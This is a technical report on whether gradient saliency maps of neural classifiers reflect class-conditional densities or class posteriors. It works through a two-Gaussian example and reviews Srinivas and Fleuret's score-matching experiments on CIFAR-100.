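# Do the gradients of a classifier's logits track the class-conditional density or the class posterior?

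## Logits, posteriors, class densities and their gradients

A gradient map, or saliency map, is a common way to explain why a neural network gave an image its label. It shows the derivative of the network's score for that label with respect to each pixel, so the bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Computing the map requires only the trained network and one backward pass, but it is less clear what the map describes.

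Suppose the label is "dog" and the gradient map is bright over the animal's muzzle. A change there might make the photograph more typical of dog photographs, or it might make "dog" a better answer than "wolf", "cat" and the other labels. A lawn in the background may be typical of dog photographs, but if it is just as typical of cat photographs, it doesn't favour "dog" over "cat". Typicality among dogs depends on the class-conditional density p(x | y), which is how probable the input x is among inputs of class y. The choice between labels depends on the posterior p(y | x), the probability of class y given the input. Ordinary classifiers learn to predict p(y | x) and are not explicitly trained to model p(x | y). Yet Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argued that the usual gradient maps describe p(x | y), since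 one can read a classifier's logits as unnormalised log-densities.

### What a classifier computes

A neural classifier for C classes turns an input x, here a list of pixel values, into C raw numbers f_1(x), …, f_C(x), one per class. These are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, for example, logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.881, and so do logits of 103 and 101.

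Training compares these probabilities with the correct labels using the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p_y(x), where y is the correct class. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.881 has a loss of 0.127, and one that gives it 0.119 has a loss of 2.127. As Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) recall in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, the average loss over the population of inputs and labels is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the true labels given the input, which does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones, which measures their mismatch and is zero when the softmax output equals p(y | x). The target of training is therefore p(y | x), the class posterior. The frequency of each input determines how much a mistake on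 it counts toward the average loss, but the network never has to output that frequency.

A model that learns the posterior directly in this way is a discriminative classifier. A generative classifier instead models the class-conditional density p(x | y) of each class and the prior p(y), the overall frequency of the class, and then computes the posterior with Bayes' rule. Summing p(y) p(x | y) over the classes gives the marginal density p(x), which is how probable the input is regardless of its label. Loog (2017) points out in *Supervised Classification* that the joint distribution of inputs and labels determines the posterior, but not vice versa.

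*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, by Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, gives a schematic example of the information that posteriors leave out. An ordinary input has posteriors of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and class-conditional densities of 6.3 and 6.1. An unrelated input has similarly balanced posteriors, 0.42 and 0.58, but densities of only 0.014 and 0.017. Posteriors must sum to one for any input, so they can be similar whether an image fits both classes or neither, while the densities are much lower when it fits neither.

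A classifier can be accurate and still be a very poor model of its inputs. Mackowiak and colleagues trained a family of invertible networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying the weight on classification relative to modelling the images. As that weight increased, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.3% (a standard ResNet-50 network reached 77.4%), while the fit to the density of images worsened from 4.34 to 47.01 bits per dimension. These networks are unusual, and the result may not carry over to ordinary ones.

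### Maps of logits and maps of probabilities

The standard reference for gradient maps is *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), who trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million images in 1000 classes. If a class's logit were a linear function of the pixels, the weight on each pixel would measure how much that pixel matters to the class. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the logit by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. For a colour image, they took the largest absolute derivative across each pixel's three colour channels. The vector of derivatives before this last step is the logit gradient, ∇f_i(x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input.

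Simonyan and colleagues explained their preference for the logit over the softmax probability when describing a related technique, which generates an image from scratch by increasing a class's output. Lowering the logits of all the other classes can raise the probability of "dog", which is the same ambiguity as in the dog map. They wanted the procedure to concentrate on the dog, so they maximised the logit. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking. Maximising the logit may still not achieve what they wanted, since nothing yet guarantees that the "dog" logit is about dogs alone.

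They then used the maps to locate objects in the localisation task of a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their method, had training data on object positions. The maps therefore carry information about where the object is. This does not help decide between the two readings, because the pixels on a dog can affect both how typical the image is of dogs and whether it is more likely to show a dog than a cat.

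An earlier paper, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), defined the explanation of a two-class decision as the gradient of the probability p(y | x). Its iris example shows how such an explanation depends on the alternatives. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from a single class containing *setosa* and *virginica*. The gradients showed that *setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* by their smaller petals and *virginica* flowers by their larger ones, so petal size mattered in opposite directions within one class.

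Later writers have not always distinguished logits from probabilities. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses one symbol for the "probability or logits" of a class. This is harmless for ranking the classes, since the largest logit always belongs to the most probable class, but the gradients of a class's logit and its probability can point in quite different directions.

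### Bayes' rule for gradients

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-density with respect to the input its score. The score points in the direction in which the density increases fastest, and its length is the relative rate of that increase. It is zero at a peak of the density. Simonyan and colleagues use "class score" in an unrelated sense, for what this report calls the logit.

Bayes' rule gives the class-conditional density as

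p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x. The prior p(y) does not depend on the input, so its gradient is zero, and what remains is

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(x)

The class-conditional score equals the gradient of the log-posterior plus the marginal score, ∇ log p(x). The two possible interpretations of a gradient map therefore differ only by the marginal score, which is the same for every class and points towards inputs that are more probable regardless of their label.

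Classifier guidance uses this identity to steer diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The diffusion model has learned the marginal score of noisy images. To make it produce dogs, one adds the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for "dog" to that score at each step. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) derives the method in the same few lines. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that a weight of one on the classifier's gradient recovers the true class-conditional score, while a larger weight typically gives images that match the class more closely but vary less. The marginal score is needed because the gradient of the classifier's log-probability does not itself contain the class-conditional score.

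The marginal score also has a useful expansion. Because p(x) is a sum over classes, its score is the average of the class-conditional scores, each weighted by the posterior of its class. Substituting this into the identity gives

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The posterior gradient for "dog" is the dog score minus the average score over all the classes, so any component that pushes equally towards typical examples of every class cancels. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) uses the two-class counterpart, in which the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log ratio of the two class densities. The marginal density p(x) cancels in that ratio, so comparing labels cannot reveal it.

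Logits obey an equation of the same shape. Taking the logarithm of the softmax and differentiating yields

∇ log p_i(x) = ∇f_i(x) − Σ_j p_j(x) ∇f_j(x)

or, with the terms rearranged,

∇f_i(x) = ∇ log p_i(x) + ∇ log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

This equation has the same form as Bayes' rule for gradients. The first term on the right is the gradient of the network's log-posterior. The last term, the gradient of the logarithm of the summed exponentials, is common to all classes and takes the place of the marginal score. If that logarithm differs from log p(x) only by a constant, and the network's posterior is correct, the logit gradient is the class-conditional score. If the logarithm is constant across inputs, the logit gradient is the gradient of the network's log-posterior. If it varies in some other way, the logit gradient would match neither. The dispute is about which of these cases holds for networks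 trained in practice.

### An example with two Gaussian classes

With two features and two bell-shaped classes one can compute every quantity by hand. Let the classes, "plus" and "minus", be equally frequent. Both follow a Gaussian distribution, plus with mean (1, 0) and minus with mean (−1, 0), and they share the covariance matrix

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], with inverse Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

The score of a Gaussian with mean μ is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ). At x = (2, 1), the offset from the plus mean is (1, 1) and the class-conditional score of plus is (0, −1), so lowering the second feature and leaving the first alone makes the input more typical of plus. This is because the features are correlated. Among plus inputs whose second feature is 1, the most common value of the first is 2, which this input already has. Among plus inputs whose first feature is 2, the most common value of the second is 0.5,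 so 1 is too high.

The posterior can be computed from the log-odds, the log of the ratio of the two posteriors. When the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the log-odds are linear in the input, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This is a textbook result that Loog also covers. Here the weights are (2, −2) and the constant is zero, so the log-odds are 2x₁ − 2x₂ and their gradient is (2, −2) everywhere. At (2, 1) the log-odds equal 2, so the posterior of plus is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. The gradient of the log-posterior is the log-odds gradient times the posterior of the other class, so here it is 0.119 × (2, −2) = (0.238, −0.238). Subtracting this from the class-conditional score gives the marginal score, (−0.238, −0.762).

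At this point, a map of the class-conditional score would be dark on the first feature and bright on the second, while a map of the posterior gradient would show both at the same brightness. The contrast is sharper at other points.

| Input | Posterior of plus | Density of plus, relative to its peak | Class-conditional score | Log-posterior gradient | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.238, −0.238) | (−0.238, 0.238) |
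| (2, 1) | 0.881 | 0.607 | (0, −1) | (0.238, −0.238) | (−0.238, −0.762) |
| (5, 1) | 0.9997 | 0.007 | (−3, 2) | (0.0007, −0.0007) | (−3.001, 2.001) |

The input (1, 0) is the mean of the plus class, where the class density is highest, so the class-conditional score is zero and its map would be blank. The posterior gradient is not zero, because moving further from the minus class still makes plus more probable. It is identical to the gradient at (2, 1), because the step between the two points runs parallel to the decision boundary and changes how typical the input is without changing the odds.

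At (5, 1) the gradients of the class density and the posterior have opposite signs in both features. The input is very unusual for plus, with less than one per cent of the peak density, but the posterior for plus is nearly 1 because the input is even more unusual for minus. Decreasing the first feature and increasing the second would make the input more typical of plus but lower the posterior. The opposite change would raise the posterior, but there is almost no room for it to rise, so the log-posterior gradient is close to zero while the log-odds gradient is still (2, −2). The gradients of a class's probability, log-probability and log-odds always point in the same direction, but their lengths can differ by orders of magnitude.

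The second feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. On its own it is statistically independent of the class, so a classifier that used it alone could do no better than chance. Its weight in the posterior gradient is still as large as the first feature's, because the two features share noise. The first feature equals the class signal (plus or minus one) plus the second feature plus some further noise of its own, so subtracting the second feature from the first removes the shared noise. This raises the best possible accuracy from 76% with the first feature alone to 84% with both.

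Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that it may improve predictions by carrying information about the noise, even though it has no statistical association with the target. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed the general form of this two-Gaussian problem and found that the gradient of the optimal classifier gives the suppressor a non-zero weight whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. They consider this a flaw in the gradient, because under their definition a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The objection is fair if the map is read as a list of features associated with the class, but the weight correctly describes how the optimal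 classifier's output responds to its inputs. Switching to the class-conditional score would not help, because at (2, 1) that score puts all its weight on the suppressor.

In a second pair of classes, plus has mean (1, −1), minus has mean (−1, 1), and both have the identity matrix as covariance. The log-odds are again 2x₁ − 2x₂, so the posterior and its gradient match those of the first pair at every input. But the second feature now differs between the classes as much as the first does, and the class-conditional score of plus at (2, 1) is (−1, −2) instead of (0, −1). Someone who knew only the posterior, even perfectly, could therefore not tell which pair of classes had produced the data.

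A trained network only approximates the posterior, and small errors in a function can be large errors in its gradient. Adding 0.01 sin(1000 x₁) to the log-odds of the example moves the posterior at (2, 1) by at most about 0.001, which no test of accuracy would detect, but it makes the first component of the log-odds gradient swing between −8 and 12. Sahu and colleagues use high-frequency perturbations of this kind to build classifiers whose loss approaches the optimum while the error of their gradients grows without limit. They also prove that, for the noisy inputs of diffusion models, a small excess loss guarantees a small gradient error if the classifier is about as smooth as the true posterior. Apart from logarithmic factors, cutting the excess loss a hundredfold cuts the bound on the squared gradient error only tenfold.

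Even an exactly correct posterior does not determine a network's logits. For the original pair of classes, a network with the correct posterior could have logits of 2x₁ − 2x₂ for plus and 0 for minus, so its logit gradient for plus would be (2, −2). Another could use the logarithms of the two class densities, which would make the gradient for plus (0, −1) at (2, 1). A third could use x₁ − x₂ for plus and its negative for minus, so that the logits have a mean of zero and the gradient for plus is (1, −1). All three output 0.881 at (2, 1) and agree everywhere else, so their cross-entropy loss is the same on any data. If training favours one of them, the cause must lie outside that loss, in the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser or an added penalty.

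## The case for the class-conditional density

In a paper at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, Srinivas and Fleuret started from the fact that networks with the same posterior can have very different logit gradients, as the three Gaussian networks illustrate. The posterior alone therefore cannot explain why the gradient maps of real networks look sensible. They hypothesized that the maps look sensible because the logits implicitly define a density model that resembles the true distribution of images in each class, although nobody set out to train that model.

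### One function added to every logit

Take a network with logits f_i(x) and add the same differentiable function g(x) to all of them. The factor exp(g(x)) then appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

exp(f_i(x) + g(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x) + g(x)) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇g but leaves the class probabilities unchanged at every input. The cross-entropy loss on any data, and its gradient with respect to the input, therefore stay the same too. The three Gaussian networks differ only by such shared shifts. For instance, adding the log-density of the minus class to both logits of the network with logits 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 0 turns them into the log-densities of the two classes.

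Adding the same function g of the input to every logit can give any one class any gradient map. Setting g = h − f_dog, for example, makes the "dog" logit equal to any chosen function h. Every other logit also shifts by g, so the difference between any two logit gradients stays the same. That difference is the gradient of the log ratio of two posteriors. In a network with 1000 classes, each pixel has 1000 derivatives, one per logit. The posterior fixes the differences between them, which leaves one number per pixel free. That number is a small part of the total, but it contributes to every pixel in the map of a single logit.

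Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, described the extreme case of a pixel or hidden unit that raises all logits at the same rate K. It has no effect on any probability, but a logit-gradient map gives it importance K. If two such units had very different values of K, the map would rank one far above the other, although neither affects the classification. Lerma and Lucas noted that two training runs could in principle produce networks with the same outputs but contradictory maps.

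*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) builds a network of this kind from VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It sums the activations in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplies the sum by 10 and adds the result to every logit. It then explains the network's outputs with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap by weighting the activations of a late convolutional layer using the gradient of a class's output with respect to them. In the paper's examples, the heatmaps computed from the logits moved to the upper left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the heatmaps computed from the softmax probabilities did not change.

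Lerma and Lucas show only a few images, but the algebra guarantees that the probability heatmaps will stay the same for every image. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) writes out the cancellation for Grad-CAM. Before the method discards negative values, the heatmap for the probability of class c is

p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k)

where E_k is the heatmap for the logit of class k. Anything that all the logit heatmaps have in common drops out of the differences.

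Further training would not repair the altered VGG19. The loss does not depend on the added term, so no error signal flows back through it, and the weights would change exactly as they would in the original network. Cross-entropy is therefore the same whether a shared shift is sensible or misleading. But Lerma and Lucas added the misleading shift by hand, so their demonstration shows that an accurate network can have arbitrary logit gradients, not that networks trained in the usual way do. Whether they do depends on how the initial weights and the training steps affect the part that the logits share.

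### Ripples in the loss

One could differentiate the loss instead of the logits. The loss gradient is the log-posterior gradient with the sign reversed, so shifts shared by all the logits do not affect it. Srinivas and Fleuret's second argument against this approach is that a small change in the loss can greatly change its gradient. Adding a sine wave of height ε and frequency m across all D input values changes the loss by at most ε, but the absolute changes in its derivatives can sum to m × ε × D. The sine added to the log-odds in the Gaussian example was a change of this kind.

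A classifier's posterior can be close to the true one at every input and still have gradients that are far off. This is a problem for anyone who reads gradient maps as descriptions of the posterior, but it doesn't help the density view, because an implicit density within 0.1 per cent of the true one at every input could also have a score that was far off. This can happen with any function known only approximately. Smoothness limits the problem, because a small ripple cannot be steep if the function's slope cannot change quickly. But smoothness does not prevent a shared shift, where the same function of the input is added to every logit. Even a linear shift with a small slope changes every logit gradient.

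An experiment with language models shows that posterior gradients can be manipulated in practice. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged text classifiers based on the language model BERT with a small second network trained to give nearly uniform predictions but large loss gradients on irrelevant words. On sentiment analysis, the merged classifier made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but the share of sentences in which the first word received the highest importance rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. If the second network's predictions had been exactly uniform for every input, it would have added the same amount to every logit and left the loss gradients unchanged. The effect must therefore come from small but steep differences between its logits, much as in the sine argument. With Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients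 along a path from a blank input to the actual one, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, because small rises and falls mostly cancel along the path.

Srinivas and Fleuret also worried that noise from training could easily swamp the loss gradient on inputs that a network classifies with great confidence, because the gradient is close to zero there. This worry seems overstated. With two classes, high confidence scales down the whole log-odds gradient, including any noise in it, so the map becomes fainter but its direction is no less reliable.

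### Logits as log-densities

The shared shift shows that the posterior does not determine the logit gradients, but not what they describe instead. For that, Srinivas and Fleuret turned to a joint density of inputs and labels that one can define from the logits of any classifier:

p(x, i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

Here Z is the integral of Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) over all inputs, so the total probability is one. Summing the joint density over the classes gives the density of the input, p(x) = Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) / Z. Dividing the joint density by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the softmax, so the posterior under the joint density is the one the network outputs.

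To get the class-conditional density one divides by the frequency of the class instead. This frequency does not depend on x, so

log p(x | i) = f_i(x) + constant, and therefore ∇ log p(x | i) = ∇f_i(x)

The gradient of each logit is the class-conditional score of the classifier's implicit density model. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit does not change the model's posterior, but it multiplies the model's density at each input by exp(g(x)), up to normalisation. Two networks that always predict the same label can therefore assign entirely different densities to the inputs.

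The connection between softmax and class densities is as old as the name "softmax". In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle (1990) proposed the normalised exponential to make a network's outputs proper probabilities. He also noted that if a network computes the likelihood of the input under each class, and the classes are equally frequent, dividing each likelihood by their sum gives the posterior. In one of his networks, the logit of a class was minus the squared distance between the input and a centre for that class. Up to a constant, this is the log-density of a round Gaussian, so the logit gradient tracks the class-conditional density by construction and points straight at the centre.

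Training this network to classify made it describe the data less accurately. It was tested on a ten-class problem with two features derived from measurements of speech sounds. The centres started at the class means, where they best fit the inputs of each class. Training on the labels moved them away, and accuracy on new data rose from 68% to 78%. After training, the logit gradients no longer pointed at the class means. Bridle's explanation was that the assumed densities usually have the wrong form in practice, and that classification depends only on how the densities compare with one another.

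He added that even a model with the wrong covariance can have a posterior of the right form, although its class means may lie far from those of the data. For example, the true means of the plus and minus classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose a network models both as round Gaussians with unit variance, centred on (101, 99) for plus and (99, 101) for minus. The difference between the two log-densities is 2x₁ − 2x₂, so the network's posterior is exactly correct at every input. Its implicit density is a valid density, but it has almost no relation to the distribution of the inputs. At (2, 1), the logit gradient for plus is (99, 98), which points towards a region that contains practically no data.

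Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, extended the idea to modern networks of any design. Logits specify a density only up to its normalising constant, as an energy-based model does. They described the shared part of the logits as an "extra degree of freedom" that ordinary classifiers leave unused, and used it by adding a second training term that fits p(x) to the data. Srinivas and Fleuret's claim is more surprising because it concerns networks trained without that term.

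The construction's one technical condition is that Z must be finite. The Gaussian network with logits 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 0 fails this condition because exp(0) is 1 everywhere, so its integral over the whole plane is infinite. The condition hardly matters for images, because pixel values lie in a limited range and the logits of a standard network are bounded on that range, which makes the integral finite.

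A more serious limitation is that this joint density is only one of infinitely many with the same posterior. For any density q(x) over the inputs, p_i(x) q(x) is a joint density whose posterior is the network's softmax output. The logits correspond to one particular q, proportional to Σ_j exp(f_j(x)), which does not affect the network's predictions. If q were constant over the pixel range, the class-conditional score would instead be the gradient of the log-posterior. ∇f_i is therefore the score of an implicit density by definition, even in a randomly initialised network, so this fact alone is not evidence about the density of real images.

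### Generated images and deleted pixels

The density reading also applies to two other techniques that rely on logits. One is the procedure Simonyan and colleagues used to generate images from scratch, which repeatedly changes an image to raise a class's logit. If the logit is a log-density plus a constant, this procedure climbs the implicit class-conditional density towards a peak, or mode. The resulting image is more typical of the class, under the implicit model, than any similar image.

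Adding random noise at each step turns the climb into Langevin dynamics, a standard way to draw samples from a density:

x_{t+1} = x_t + (α/2) ∇f_i(x_t) + noise of variance α

If the step size α shrinks on a suitable schedule, the procedure produces typical samples from the implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore treat generating inputs with a high logit as a form of sampling from the model p(x | i).

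This explains how the generated images can show so much that is irrelevant to the choice between labels. It also means that the images depend on the shared shift. For the Gaussian network whose logits are the two log-densities, climbing the plus logit from any starting point ends at the class mean, (1, 0). For the network with logits 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 0, the climb never ends, because the plus logit keeps rising as the first feature grows and the second falls. Someone comparing the two results might conclude that only one network had learned what a plus looks like, although both classify every input identically.

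The other technique is the pixel-deletion test, which researchers use to judge gradient maps. They replace the pixels that a map ranks as most or least important with a neutral value and record how much the network's output changes. Call the original image x and the altered one x′. If the recorded output is the logit, then

exp(f_i(x′) − f_i(x)) = p(x′ | i) / p(x | i)

because the normalising constant cancels. The test measures a density ratio, that is, how much less typical of the class the image has become under the implicit model. A grey patch might lower the logit of "dog" because grey patches are rare in photographs of any kind, while the network remains just as sure that it sees a dog and not a cat.

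The Gaussian classes show how large the problem is. We start at (2, 1) and "delete" a feature by setting it to 0, its average over both classes. The table gives the gradient and the change in the plus logit caused by the deletion for four networks, including the one with the faraway centres.

| Logit for plus | Logit gradient at (2, 1) | Change after deleting the first feature | Change after deleting the second feature |
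|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − 2x₂ | (2, −2) | −4 | +2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | −2 | +1 |
| True log-density of plus | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| Log-density of a round Gaussian centred on (101, 99) | (99, 98) | −200 | −98.5 |

In all four networks the posterior of plus is 0.881 with both features, 0.119 without the first and 0.982 without the second. Deleting the second feature therefore makes plus more probable in every network, but the logit of plus may rise, stay the same or fall steeply. Srinivas and Fleuret recommended scoring the test by the change in accuracy instead, which depends only on the labels that the network predicts. Another problem with scoring by the logit is that the same shift, shared by all the logits, affects both the map and the test. A map may therefore do well on the test simply because it highlights pixels that affect all the logits.

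### Why ordinary gradients have structure

Only the last step of the argument concerns what training actually produces. The logit gradients of standard image classifiers contain recognisable structure related to the object, although nothing in the cross-entropy loss requires it. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that

∇f_i(x) = ∇ log p_model(x | i) ≈ ∇ log p_data(x | i)

where p_model is the implicit density and p_data the true one. The equality follows from the definition of the implicit density, and the approximation is the hypothesis. In the Gaussian example, it would predict that training leads to a network whose gradient for plus at (2, 1) is close to (0, −1), when (2, −2), (1, −1) and even (99, 98) would serve classification equally well.

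They stated this with varying confidence. In the abstract, they wrote that the structure of the gradients "may be due to" the match between the two densities. On their conference poster, they listed as a finding that the structure depends on p(x | y) and not on p(y | x). The poster separates the two too sharply, because the implicit class densities and the implied class frequencies together determine the network's posterior through Bayes' rule. If a pixel's effect on the log ratio of two class posteriors changes, at least one of the two logit gradients must change too. The logit gradients therefore can't be independent of the posterior, though they can contain information that the posterior doesn't.

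The structure of the maps could also have a simpler source, the network's log-posterior gradient, which every logit gradient contains along with a term common to all classes. If the muzzle distinguishes a dog from a wolf, the log-posterior gradient will be large there, and so will the logit gradient unless the common term hides it. The shared-shift argument shows that the common term could have spoiled the map, but the map could look good because that term is small, even if it resembles nothing in the data.

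Supporting the hypothesis therefore requires evidence that the common term matches the marginal score. A structured gradient map of a single logit cannot provide that evidence, because it combines the common term with the log-posterior gradient.

Bridle's speech experiment gives some reason for doubt. His logits were log-densities by design and started out fitted to the data, but training on the labels made the fit worse. His model was very simple, though, with two input features, and a deep network might behave differently. Srinivas and Fleuret said the cause of any such match in standard networks was an open question. One possible cause they mentioned is that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may act as a mild penalty on large gradients. They could not compare logit gradients with the true scores directly, because nobody knows the density of natural photographs,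 so they tested the hypothesis indirectly. They trained some networks to have a better implicit density and others a worse one, and checked whether the gradient maps improved or deteriorated accordingly.

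## Experiments that train the logits to act as densities

In *Gradient Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of their conference paper, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used score matching to improve a network's implicit density without knowing the true one. Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, fits the gradient of a model's log-density rather than the density itself.

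### Score matching

The starting point is the squared difference between the model's score and the data's score, averaged over the data:

J = E ½ ‖∇ log p_model(x) − ∇ log p_data(x)‖²

The normalising constant Z does not depend on x, so it has no effect on the gradient. The data's score is unknown, but after expanding the square, only the cross term contains both scores. In one dimension, with s(x) for the model's score, that term is the average of −s(x) p′_data(x)/p_data(x). Averaging over the data multiplies it by p_data(x), which cancels the denominator. Integration by parts then turns −∫ s(x) p′_data(x) dx into ∫ s′(x) p_data(x) dx, provided that the density vanishes at the ends of the range. This is the average slope of the model's score, which one can estimate from training examples alone. In many dimensions the result is

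J = E[ trace(∇² log p_model(x)) + ½ ‖∇ log p_model(x)‖² ] + constant

Here ∇² is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a Gaussian model of a single feature with the correct mean and variance 1/u, fitted to data with variance V, the first term is −u and the second is ½Vu². The first term decreases as the model's peak at the data sharpens, while the second decreases as the density flattens. Their sum is lowest at u = 1/V, where the model has the same variance as the data.

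In a classifier, the logit gradient is the class-conditional score of the implicit density model, so one can add the same two terms, computed for the logit of the correct class, to the cross-entropy loss. The table gives the score-matching objective, without its constant and averaged over inputs of both classes, for five networks in the example of the plus and minus classes. All five have the correct posterior, so they have the same cross-entropy. The middle column gives half the squared gradient norm on its own.

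| Logits | Half the squared gradient norm | Score-matching objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ and its negative | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithms of the two posteriors | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| True log-densities of the two classes | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Log-densities of round Gaussians centred on (101, 99) and (99, 101) | 10,002 | 10,000 |

Both columns rule out the faraway Gaussians, but they disagree about the best network. Score matching selects the true log-densities, while the gradient norm alone selects the log-posteriors. This holds beyond the example. If the network's posterior is correct, the average squared norm splits into two parts:

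E ‖∇f_y(x)‖² = E ‖∇ log p_y(x)‖² + E ‖∇ log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))‖²

The cross term is zero because the gradients of the log-posteriors, weighted by the posteriors, sum to zero. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change only the second part, which is smallest when the sum of the exponentiated logits is constant across inputs. If the posterior is correct, penalizing the gradient norm therefore moves the logit gradient towards the gradient of the log-posterior, while score matching moves it towards the class-conditional score.

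### Curvature from one extra forward pass

The images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, have 3072 pixel values each, so the Hessian of a single logit has more than nine million entries. A standard shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, averages vᵀ∇²f v over random vectors v, but it needs two backward passes for each vector. Srinivas and Fleuret found a cheaper estimate. For a small noise vector v,

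f_i(x + v) − f_i(x) ≈ ∇f_i(x)·v + ½ vᵀ∇²f_i(x) v

If the noise has mean zero and variance σ² in every pixel value, the first term on the right averages to zero and the second to σ²/2 times the trace. The trace is therefore approximately

h(x) = (2/σ²) E_v[ f_i(x + v) − f_i(x) ]

which requires only one additional forward pass per noise vector. For the true log-density of plus, for example, the trace is −3 everywhere, so noise with σ = 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.015 on average. In effect, score matching rewards a network for giving noisy copies of a training image a lower logit than the image itself. With few noise vectors the first term doesn't fully cancel, and the error it leaves grows as σ shrinks, so σ can't be made arbitrarily small.

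A naive version of this training breaks down. If the data for the one-feature Gaussian consist of a single point, V is zero and the objective falls without limit as the peak sharpens. A flexible network can do the same at every training image, which sends the trace towards minus infinity. Adding noise to the inputs, a remedy from earlier work on score matching, did not help. Srinivas and Fleuret instead penalised the square of the estimated trace, so the full loss for an image of class i was

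cross-entropy + λ ( h(x) + ½ ‖∇f_i(x)‖² + μ h(x)² )

with λ = 10⁻³ and μ = 10⁻⁴ in the main experiment. With this μ, h + μh² is lowest at h = −5000, so a network gains nothing by sharpening the peaks further. The penalty is a heuristic, and it means that even perfect training would not exactly recover the true score.

### Four networks on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. The first used cross-entropy alone, and the second added score matching. The third used what they called anti-score-matching, which reversed the trace term to make the implicit density worse, rewarding the network for a larger trace up to a threshold of 1000. The fourth added only a penalty on the squared norm of the logit gradient.

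They then generated images from each network by starting from random inputs and adjusting them to increase the logit of a chosen class. They measured sample quality by the accuracy of a separately trained classifier on these images.

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
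| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, though those from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks were smoother and less noisy. The separate classifier also measures only whether an image has features that distinguish its class from the others, which is narrower than density. A network's log-posterior gradient alone could supply those features.

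As a second check, Srinivas and Fleuret added Gaussian noise η of increasing strength to the images and plotted exp(f_i(x + η) − f_i(x)), the density of the noisy image relative to the clean one under the implicit model. A density concentrated on real photographs should give values below one. The ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to clean ones, and anti-score-matching made the curve rise faster. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks tolerated more noise. This confirms that the penalties changed the logits as intended, but it is not independent evidence for a good density, because h(x) averages the same logit differences that they plotted.

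In the remaining tests, Srinivas and Fleuret evaluated the gradient maps themselves by pixel deletion. They replaced the pixels that a map ranked as least relevant with the image's mean value and measured the network's accuracy, which should stay high if the map is good. When each network used its own gradients, the score-matched and gradient-norm networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But the first two might have been better at classifying damaged images, so a second test used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the inputs of the same ordinary network. The score-matched and gradient-norm gradients again did best, identifying the ordinary network's irrelevant pixels better than its own gradients did. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

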